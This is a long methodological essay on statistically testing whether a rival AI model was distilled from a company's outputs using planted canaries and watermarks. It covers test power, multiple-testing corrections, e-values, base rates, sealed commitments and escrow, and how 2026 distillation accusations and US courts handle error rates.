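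The company should calculate the test's power before running it and decide which signals it is prepared to miss. If the power was 17%, a negative result is very weak evidence that the suspect is innocent. Low power also means that innocent models make up a larger share of those flagged, even though each innocent model's risk of being flagged is unchanged.

Enlarging the test is more defensible than loosening the threshold, but it magnifies small biases, as the earlier comparison of canary and control prompts showed. This may have happened in Shetty and colleagues' experiments. They also tested the model before it had seen any marked documents, and the four sets gave p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. If the test were valid and the sets independent, three or more p-values of 0.02 or less would occur about once in 30,000 trials.

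None of these p-values is below the threshold of $10^{-4}$, so none counts as a false positive. But if the p-value of 0.003 reflects a real bias, doubling the number of documents from 500 to 1,000 would lower it to about 0.00005, and the test would flag an innocent model. The test has no random draw to prevent this. Instead, it assumes that the suspect and the scoring model react to paraphrases in the same way. The owner could avoid that assumption by choosing at random which of the ten paraphrases to publish and ranking it against the other nine.

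Even a randomised test can have small biases, for instance if the test prompts slightly favour the planted names. With 350,000 canaries, a bias that raises an innocent model's match probability from 0.1 to 0.102 leads to a false accusation 80% of the time, because the test can't distinguish the bias from a distilled model's signal of the same size. A large test also detects fainter traces of marked answers that a developer innocently crawled from the web.

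The company can protect innocent developers by building an allowance into the null hypothesis, for example by assuming only that an innocent model's match probability is at most 0.105. Detecting a signal of one-tenth strength then takes about 6,500 canaries instead of 3,500. A signal of one-hundredth strength has a match probability of 0.102, which is below that limit, so no number of canaries will reliably detect it.

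## Many suspects, repeated tests and the chance that a flagged model is innocent

A 1% level limits the chance of a false accusation in one planned test, but a company that suspects distillation will rarely run only one. It may test every rival's model, test again whenever a rival releases a new version, and try several languages or kinds of canary.

If nobody has distilled a company's model and the company tests 50 other models at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false accusation is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, assuming the results are independent. Each developer still faces only a 1% risk, but the public hears about the flagged model and not about the other 49.

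### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall limit on false accusations by the number of tests. For 50 suspects and an overall limit of 1%, each test runs at a level of 0.02%. The chance that at least one test wrongly flags a model can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the overall limit holds whether or not the results are independent.

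Testing at a stricter level reduces power. In the example with 20 prompts and ten names each, a single test at the 1% level needs seven matches and detects 39% of distilled models. A test at the 0.02% level needs nine matches and detects 11%. Doubling the number of prompts raises the stricter test's power to about 42%.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are wrong. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/K$, where $q$ is the chosen rate. It then flags the suspects with the $k$ smallest p-values.

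Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim for this kind of limit in *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, where they list the texts that a single model trained on. It makes sense there because a copyright case built on 100 texts can still succeed if five are listed by mistake, whereas every mistake in a list of companies is a false accusation.

The method also makes an innocent company's risk depend on how many other suspects distilled. Suppose that 20 of the 50 suspects are distillers with tiny p-values, and $q$ is 5%. An innocent suspect ranked 21st is flagged if its p-value is 2.1% or less. If nobody had distilled, the smallest p-value would need to be 0.1% or less to be flagged. With 20 distillers, the test would flag at least one innocent developer nearly half the time. False discovery rate control is therefore suitable for an internal shortlist of models to investigate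 further, but public accusations call for Bonferroni.

The number of tests includes every comparison that could have led to an accusation. If each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described had its own key, and a tester tried every key on one innocent model at the 1% level, about 240 keys would produce a match by chance. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the bound on false detections in text grows with the number of keys. Its method reserves some tokens for a single common mark, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of keys. A company could similarly test a model for a canary common to all accounts, and try the keys of particular accounts only if that first test finds a match.

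### One key for every suspect

The 40% figure assumes that errors in the 50 tests are independent. They aren't if the company uses one key for all the tests, as we can see from key 28, which flagged 18 of 30 innocent models. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which all 50 innocent models respond to a key identically.

| 50 innocent models tested at 1% | Independent errors | Identical errors |
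|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false accusation | 40% | 1% |
| Average number of false accusations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.3 | 50 |

Sharing a key makes a bad outcome rarer but much worse, and a second test with the same key only weakly confirms the first. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag unmarked text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, so the average rate is 1%. If the same numbers applied to models, an innocent model could fail the first test only if the key was one of the bad ones, so it would fail a second test with probability 10% instead of 1%. Even the 10% figure assumes that the two tests share only the key.

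Repeating a test with new prompts doesn't necessarily help. When Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on different collections of text, a key that raised too many false alarms on one collection tended to do so on others. This pattern held for red-and-green lists and for Meta's TextSeal, but hardly at all for OpenAI's textGrain, which uses longer windows.

Screening keys beforehand has limits too. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* screened 50 candidate keys for each setup, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text were closest to uniform, and checked it on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. But a key that behaves well on one kind of text may not do so on another. Dao and colleagues adjusted each key's threshold on web text, and on the least favourable collection 23.8% of keys for red-and-green lists were bad, compared with 14.7% without adjustment.

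Confirming a result requires a second test with its own random draw, and the company must have planted the material for it before the suspect trained. It could hold back half of its canaries from the first test, or mark some answers with a second key. If the first test flagged an innocent model by bad luck, the second has only its nominal chance of flagging it again. A second draw does not protect against a mistake common to both tests, such as using prompts that contain both watermarks.

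### Testing until something turns up

Suppose a company tests a suspect with 20 canaries, gets an unconvincing result, and adds another 20. If it keeps checking the p-value as the data come in, and stops once the value falls below 1%, its false alarm rate will exceed 1%. With no limit on the number of checks, it will eventually flag almost any innocent model. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1954 name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and cites a survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

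Their alternative treats a test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with £1 of imaginary money. An innocent model matches each planted name with probability 0.1, so a fair bet on a match pays £10 for every £1 staked. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a tester who makes a large profit has evidence that the odds were wrong.

Let the tester stake two-ninths of their money on a match each time. A match triples the money, and a miss leaves seven-ninths of it. If the suspect's first eight answers are match, miss, miss, match, match, miss, match, match, the money goes

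$$1 \to 3 \to 2.3 \to 1.8 \to 5.4 \to 16.3 \to 12.7 \to 38.1 \to 114$$

The factors 3 and 7/9 are the likelihood ratios for a match and a miss when distilled models match with probability 0.3. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the likelihood ratio is in general the bet that makes the money grow fastest against a single null distribution.

The final sum is an e-value, a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. If the model is innocent, the tester's money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long the betting lasts. The tester can therefore check the total after every answer and flag the suspect as soon as it reaches £100. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses the same idea to look for a watermark while a text is still being written. Its tester can also give up early, for example when the money falls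 below a tenth of the starting stake.

This freedom lowers the detection rate only slightly here. Within the first 20 prompts, the betting test catches 35% of distilled models, compared with 39% for the fixed test that requires seven matches, and both have a false alarm rate of just over 0.2%. The betting test can also continue past 20 prompts, when the fixed test ends.

New versions of a suspect model need more care because version 2 usually behaves much like version 1. If version 1 matched seven planted names by chance, version 2 will probably match them too. A match on the same canary is then no longer a 10-to-1 event, so the tester can't carry the winnings forward and bet on it again at those odds. They can carry the winnings forward if they test version 2 on canaries they haven't used yet, since those come from separate draws.

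If the company has to reuse its canaries, it can average the e-values instead of multiplying them, as *E-values* (2019) recommends for several tests of one hypothesis. Results of 20 and 180 from two versions average 100, just enough to flag the model at the 1% level, whereas multiplying them would give an unjustified 3,600. The company must decide in advance how many versions to include. It could also split the 1% level between versions beforehand, giving 0.5% to the first, 0.25% to the second, and so on.

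E-values can also help when there are many suspects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method needs the p-values to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and nobody has shown that this always holds for suspects who share a key. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the method to e-values and proved that the adapted version works under any dependence. With 50 suspects and a 5% false discovery rate, flagging one suspect requires an e-value of at least 1,000, and flagging five requires at least 200 for each. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that this version is often stricter than necessary in practice, which reduces power.

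### Combining several weak results

A company may have several results for one suspect, none of them decisive. Fisher's method combines $k$ p-values into

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

If the null is true and the p-values are independent, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Five p-values of 0.1 give a combined p-value of about 0.011.

When Sander and colleagues combine results from several languages this way, the null hypothesis is that the suspect shows no trace of the watermark in any of them. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show which language the marked text was in.

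These tests can still be independent even though they all use the same key. Their p-values are probabilities over the choice of key, and a good hash function gives unrelated green lists to different windows. Italian and English text mostly contain different windows, so a key that gives a low p-value by chance in one language is little more likely to do so in the other. But names, numbers and computer code appear in both, so the tester should apply the de-duplication rules to all the languages together.

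Fisher's method fails when the tests aren't independent. If the five p-values of 0.1 came from nearly the same prompts, they would be one result counted five times, and the false alarm probability would be 10% instead of 1.1%. One faulty test can also dominate the combined result, as *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) warns. If an innocent model gets p-values of 0.5 in four languages and $10^{-30}$ in the fifth because it copied watermarked prompts, the combined p-value is about $10^{-25}$.

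The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and doesn't assume that the tests are independent. In Sander and colleagues' example, the p-value for English alone was below $10^{-50}$, so multiplying it by five hardly matters. For weaker results, the company can calculate $X$ for the real key and for thousands of unused keys, then rank the real one among them. This rank test allows for dependence between the languages, provided the prompts don't favour the real key.

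### How many flagged models are innocent

Even a perfectly valid test doesn't tell the company how likely a flagged model is to be innocent. That also depends on how many of the suspects are guilty, which is called the base rate or prior. (Here, "guilty" means only that the model learned from the marked outputs.)

The table covers 1,000 suspects, 50 of them guilty, each given the 20-prompt test. It uses the power calculated earlier for a full-strength signal and for one diluted to a quarter of that strength.

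| Flag at | Signal | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 matches | Full | 38 | 41 | 48% |
| 5 matches | A quarter | 8.5 | 41 | 17% |
| 7 matches | Full | 20 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 7 matches | A quarter | 1.1 | 2.3 | 33% |

With a threshold of five matches, the false alarm rate is 4.3%, yet over half of the flagged models are innocent. Concluding that a flagged model has a 4.3% chance of being innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy. *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) calls this "transposing the conditionals", because it confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

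The correct calculation multiplies the prior odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19. A distilled model with a full signal is 17.6 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged at five or more matches, so the odds that a flagged model is guilty are 17.6 to 19, a probability of 48%.

That figure describes flagged models as a group, including those with eight or nine matches. A suspect with exactly five matches has a likelihood ratio of only 5.6, and so a 23% chance of being guilty. An accuser who knows the exact score should use it, because saying only that the model failed the test makes a borderline result sound as strong as an overwhelming one.

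The base rate depends on how the company finds its suspects. If account logs already put the probability of guilt at 50%, a flag at five matches raises it to 95%, or to 80% with a quarter of the signal. If the company tests every model it can find, the base rate could be well below 5%. The company also mustn't count the same evidence twice. If it suspected a model because the model had mentioned the Weinberg transform, testing the model on that transform adds little evidence.

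### The claim of 73 to 1

Weinberg proposes a likelihood ratio for use in court. Weinberg divides the simulation's reported detection rate of 73.4% by the 1% level to get "approximately 73.4", and compares this with a common cut-off of 10 for strong evidence.

Even if the likelihood ratio of 73 were right, the odds of guilt would also depend on the base rate. With a 5% base rate, a flagged model would have a 79% probability of being guilty, so about one flagged model in five would be innocent.

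With the corrected detection rate of about 50%, the ratio is only about 50 to 1. Like the 48% above, this is an average over all flagged models. For a suspect whose score barely passes the threshold, the ratio is about 15 to 1, so a 5% base rate gives a 44% probability of guilt.

The 1% in the denominator holds only if innocent models have no preference for the canary wording. Suppose all innocent and distilled models have the small preference of 0.04 from earlier. At the 1% level, the test would then flag about 9% of innocent models and 85% of distilled ones. The ratio falls to about 9 to 1, below Weinberg's cut-off.

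The numerator is just as uncertain, because it comes from the most favourable of the simulated conditions. Detection rates at the 5% level ranged from 32.8% to 77.8% depending on model size and the share of marked documents, so the ratio ranged from about 7 to 16. An accuser doesn't know which of these conditions, if any, resembles a rival's training run.

### Should the accuser leave the prior to the judge?

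Many forensic scientists would say that the accuser's expert should report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), a project group drafted guidance along these lines for nearly sixty European laboratories, and the institute has worked this way since 2010.

This division of labour is sensible because a statistician who understands canaries has no special knowledge of the contracts, emails and account logs that bear on the prior. A judge can consider all of these and start from a different prior for each company. The judge also doesn't need to correct one suspect's likelihood ratio for the 49 other models the accuser tested. If the accuser picked the suspect out of a broad search, the low prior already accounts for this.

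Iyer and Lund (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' rule describes how a person should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio, and doesn't justify multiplying a judge's prior by a number that depends on an expert's assumptions. They propose calculating the ratio under a range of assumptions to show how much it varies. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* replies that nobody expects a court to accept the expert's number without question, and that the likelihood ratio is still the most informative summary.

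The range matters in a canary test because only one of the two probabilities is known. The random draw fixes the probability that an innocent model gets exactly seven matches out of 20, but the probability for a distilled model depends on dilution, which the accuser has to guess. The table gives the likelihood ratio for this result.

| Signal left after dilution | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt from a 5% prior | Prior needed for 95% certainty |
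|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 83 | 81% | 19% |
| Half | 28 | 59% | 41% |
| A quarter | 8 | 30% | 70% |
| A tenth | 2.7 | 12% | 88% |

The ratio is at most about 94 whatever one assumes about the signal, and it reaches that maximum if distilled models match with probability 0.35. An expert who reports only the figure of 83 in effect assumes that the rival hardly diluted the canaries. Reporting the whole range answers most of Iyer and Lund's objection, at least when the draw was random and the null probabilities are therefore reliable.

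Public accusations are a harder problem because there is no judge. Most newspaper readers have never heard of a prior and will take "83 to 1" as the odds of guilt. A company that goes to the press has already decided that its prior was high enough, so it should state that prior and its reasons. The last column suggests how much other evidence it needs. If dilution may have cut the signal to a quarter, seven matches make a company 95% sure only if it was already 70% sure before the test.

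## Making an accusation others can check

Companies that accuse a rival of distillation have so far asked the public to trust their records of who used their services. The records may well be right, but outsiders can't check them. A canary test could give outsiders evidence they can check, if the company prepares for it before releasing the marked answers.

### What the accusers published in 2026

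In its February accusation, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through request metadata. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

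If these details are accurate, they are strong evidence of who sent the queries. Anthropic wrote that it wanted "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but its post includes none of the underlying records, such as IP addresses, account names or log entries. Anthropic claims "high confidence" without giving an error rate, and describes no test of the accused models.

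In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP, describes the figures for all four companies as provider-reported and "not independently verified counts".

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists 12 US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Some of the dates don't fit. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain that discrepancy, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the alleged period, in August and at the end of September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may download and use under a permissive licence. These may be drafting errors, but readers can't tell, because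 the agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot include no logs, no test of either company's models and no error rate.

OpenAI's accusation followed on 30 September. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reported for the security news site CyberScoop that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson wrote that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence for the claim", and he found no technical evidence or reasoning for it in OpenAI's post. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

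The accused have given outsiders little to check either. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1. In July, US officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

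On 27 July, China's government in turn accused US AI companies of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). After the September advisory, its Ministry of Commerce replied that the US allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

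### What logs and canaries can each show

Logs are better evidence of identity and permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the activity a breach of their terms of service, and so of contract. If a company opened fraudulent accounts to get around a regional ban, the logs could prove a breach even if the company never trained a model on the answers.

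Log analysis can also produce false alarms. Anthropic describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless alone but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A reseller with an innocent data-analysis product might produce similar traffic. Anthropic also describes a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP cautions that using such a relay doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. An accuser should therefore estimate how often its methods would attribute an innocent customer's traffic to a rival lab.

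Logs also don't show what a company did with the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation if MiniMax didn't train a model on the output.

The number of exchanges doesn't reliably indicate how much they contributed to a model. If each of the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model. But a small, carefully chosen set of answers may have a large effect if a developer uses it late in training. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the accused companies' development, but logs of requests can't establish that claim about the models.

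A canary test can show that a model learned from marked text, but it misses some uses of a teacher model. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. If DeepSeek kept only the scores, its model would not have been trained on Claude's wording or any canary in it.

The two kinds of evidence work best together. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A company that detects a campaign this early can plant a randomly drawn canary in its answers to the suspected accounts, then test the model when it is released. The agencies already advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training, and a company could add canaries at the same time.

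Hidden reasoning is another promising place for canaries. OpenAI describes protected reasoning as the model's internal record of its work, which can contain information withheld from the final answer. Honest customers don't normally see it, so OpenAI could mark far more than 1% of it without annoying them. These canaries could still spread if someone else extracted and published the reasoning. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August.

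### Sealing the plan before release

Suppose a company announces that its randomly drawn canary ranked first on a rival's model. Outsiders need to know that the company didn't choose the canary after seeing the rival's answers. A cryptographic commitment can prove this without revealing the canary in advance.

The company writes its plan in a file $m$ and generates a long random number $r$. It joins them and puts the result through a hash function $H$, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a short string of digits:

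$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Before releasing any marked answers, the company publishes $c$ somewhere that records the date. After the test it publishes $r$ and $m$, so anyone can recompute $c$. If the company had changed even one character of the plan, the recomputed value would not match the published one.

The random number keeps the plan secret in the meantime. Without it, a rival who guessed that the file read "x137 =" followed by three digits could hash all 1,000 possibilities and find the one that gives $c$. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different plans with the same hash. With SHA-256, that takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or about eleven billion years at $10^{21}$ attempts a second.

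A commitment proves when the company fixed its choice, but not that the choice was random. The company might have sealed a name that it knew most models would guess. It can rule this out by leaving part of the draw to a source that it doesn't control. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a new random number every minute. For each canary, the company seals a list of ten names, numbered 0 to 9, and a secret number $s$. It also names a future minute. When NIST publishes that minute's number $b$, the company plants the name numbered

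$$H(s \,\|\, b) \bmod 10$$

which is the remainder after dividing the hash by ten. The company can't steer the draw, because it sealed $s$ before anyone knew $b$. Rivals can't work out the planted name, because they don't know $s$.

The whole procedure would go as follows:

1. Seal the lists of names, the secret numbers, the prompts, the scoring rule, the level and the maximum number of tests.
2. Publish the hash in a public register, then make the draw with the public random number.
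3. Give an independent escrow agent a copy of everything, including the unused names.
4. Plant the drawn names and release the answers.
5. When a suspect model appears, have an outside tester score all ten names for each canary without knowing which one the company planted.
6. Reveal the draw after the tester has submitted the scores.
7. Publish the results of every test, including those that found nothing.

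The table uses the test with 20 prompts and ten names per prompt to show why each part matters. When run honestly with a threshold of seven matches, the test flags an innocent model 0.24% of the time.

| What a dishonest or careless company might do | Chance of flagging an innocent model | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the "planted" names after seeing the suspect's answers | practically certain | A dated commitment |
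| Redraw until each name sounds plausible, when only five of the ten do | up to 8.7% | A public random number |
| Seal 100 separate draws and reveal only the best | 21% | A register of all commitments |
| Try 20 scoring rules and report the best | up to about 5% | A scoring rule in the sealed plan |
| Test 50 innocent rivals and report only the hits | 11% for at least one | Publishing every test |

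(The last figure assumes that the rivals' results are independent.)

The register has to include commitments that the company never opens. Otherwise the company could abandon an inconvenient draw and start again without anyone knowing. The company can't name future suspects in advance, but it can cap their number. If it allows for 50 tests, it can divide its overall limit on false accusations among them as described earlier.

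None of these steps stops a company from framing a rival with marked answers, because the draw would still be genuine.

### Escrow and an outside tester

A commitment prevents the company from changing its plan, but doesn't force it to reveal the plan. If the test clears a rival that the company has already accused in public, the company may prefer to keep quiet. Giving an escrow agent a copy of the plan, with instructions to publish it on a fixed date, removes that choice.

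The company should also hash each canary separately, with its own random number. If one hash covered the whole collection, anyone who wanted to check one canary would have to see them all. With separate hashes, the company can reveal 20 canaries and keep another 20 secret for a second test. Keyed watermarks are harder to disclose, because anyone with the key can learn to remove or forge the mark. The company can stop using the key before disclosing it, or let the outside tester use it in confidence.

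The tester should know as little as possible. The escrow agent can send the ten names for each canary in random order, along with several models under code names. One model is the suspect, and the others date from before the marked answers existed. If the test flags an older model, there is probably a mistake in the prompts or the code.

If the suspect's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power could download the model and repeat the test once the company has revealed its draw, even years later. This could apply to Moonshot's Kimi, which Johnson describes as one of several Chinese open-source models. A closed service can change overnight, so the tester should save dated copies of its answers before the accusation becomes public. Having two testers work separately would make it harder to claim that one of them invented the answers.

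Negative results should be reported with the test's power. Suppose a company tests the six developers named by the NSA, CISA and FBI and flags none of them. Assuming independent results, if all six had distilled its model and kept the full signal, a test with a threshold of seven matches would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If dilution had reduced the signal to a quarter, it would miss all of them about 87% of the time.

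### What an accused developer can ask for

The accused developer should first ask what the company is accusing it of, since the claim that its model depends on the draw is much weaker than the claim that it deliberately distilled. It can then ask for the prompts, the model's raw answers, the code, the opened commitment and the number of other tests. If the accusation is based on logs, the developer needs account details and times to compare with its own payment and network records. A company may refuse to publish this evidence because it would show rivals how to avoid detection. A neutral investigator could examine both sides' records in confidence.

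The developer can also ask for a rerun using the canaries held in escrow. Suppose its model matched seven of the first 20 planted names, and both sides agree that five matches in the next 20 would confirm the result. The chance of failing both tests is about one in 10,000 for an innocent model and about 30% for a distilled model with the full signal.

Passing the rerun weakens the evidence against the developer but doesn't remove it. Seven matches on the first run gave a likelihood ratio of 83 to 1 in favour of distillation, assuming the full signal. A distilled model passes the rerun, with fewer than five matches, 24% of the time and an innocent one 96% of the time, so a pass cuts the ratio to about 21 to 1. The two sides should agree beforehand how to interpret a split result, because otherwise each will cite only the run that supports its case.

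Once the company reveals the planted text, the developer can search its training data for it. A match would identify the file, and perhaps the supplier. With the watermark key, an auditor could also scan the data for watermarked passages. Scanning the data should work much better than testing the model, where the watermark is fainter.

Finding nothing in the training data is weaker evidence, because the developer may have deleted the relevant file, searched only some of its data, or trained on a paraphrase that no longer contains the exact words. A developer that expects accusations could publish a hash of its training files when it trains each model. An auditor could then confirm that the files are unchanged, but not that they include everything the model was trained on.

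### How a US court would treat the error rate

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side presenting an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested a scientific method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The Court treated these as flexible considerations and set no maximum error rate.

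A randomised canary test is strong on error rate because the expert can calculate it from the draw. The sealed plan also provides a standard for running the test. The test is weaker on general acceptance, since the methods are new and most of the evidence comes from researchers' own small models. A test whose error rate comes only from simulated scores, like the one Weinberg proposed for court, would be much easier to challenge.

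A defence lawyer could still object that the calculated rate leaves out human error. Suppose one test in 200 contains a mistake, such as watermarked prompts, that flags an innocent model. The real false alarm rate is then about 0.7% instead of 0.24%, and a stricter threshold can't bring it below 0.5%. Blind trials on innocent models would help because they test the people and the software along with the statistics. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent trials without a false alarm would support a rate below 1%.

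The expert also shouldn't claim more than the data support. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. A canary expert risks this by inferring a knowing breach of contract from dependence on the draw.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies published their accusations in blog posts and an advisory, which don't have to satisfy Rule 702. The White House memo of April 2026 doesn't have to satisfy it either. In that memo, reported by ASIS International, science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that China was distilling US models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

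Government action against a foreign developer may not require courtroom proof either. The US Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. No rule requires an error rate for those facts. Such a restriction could also hurt companies that nobody has accused. China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).
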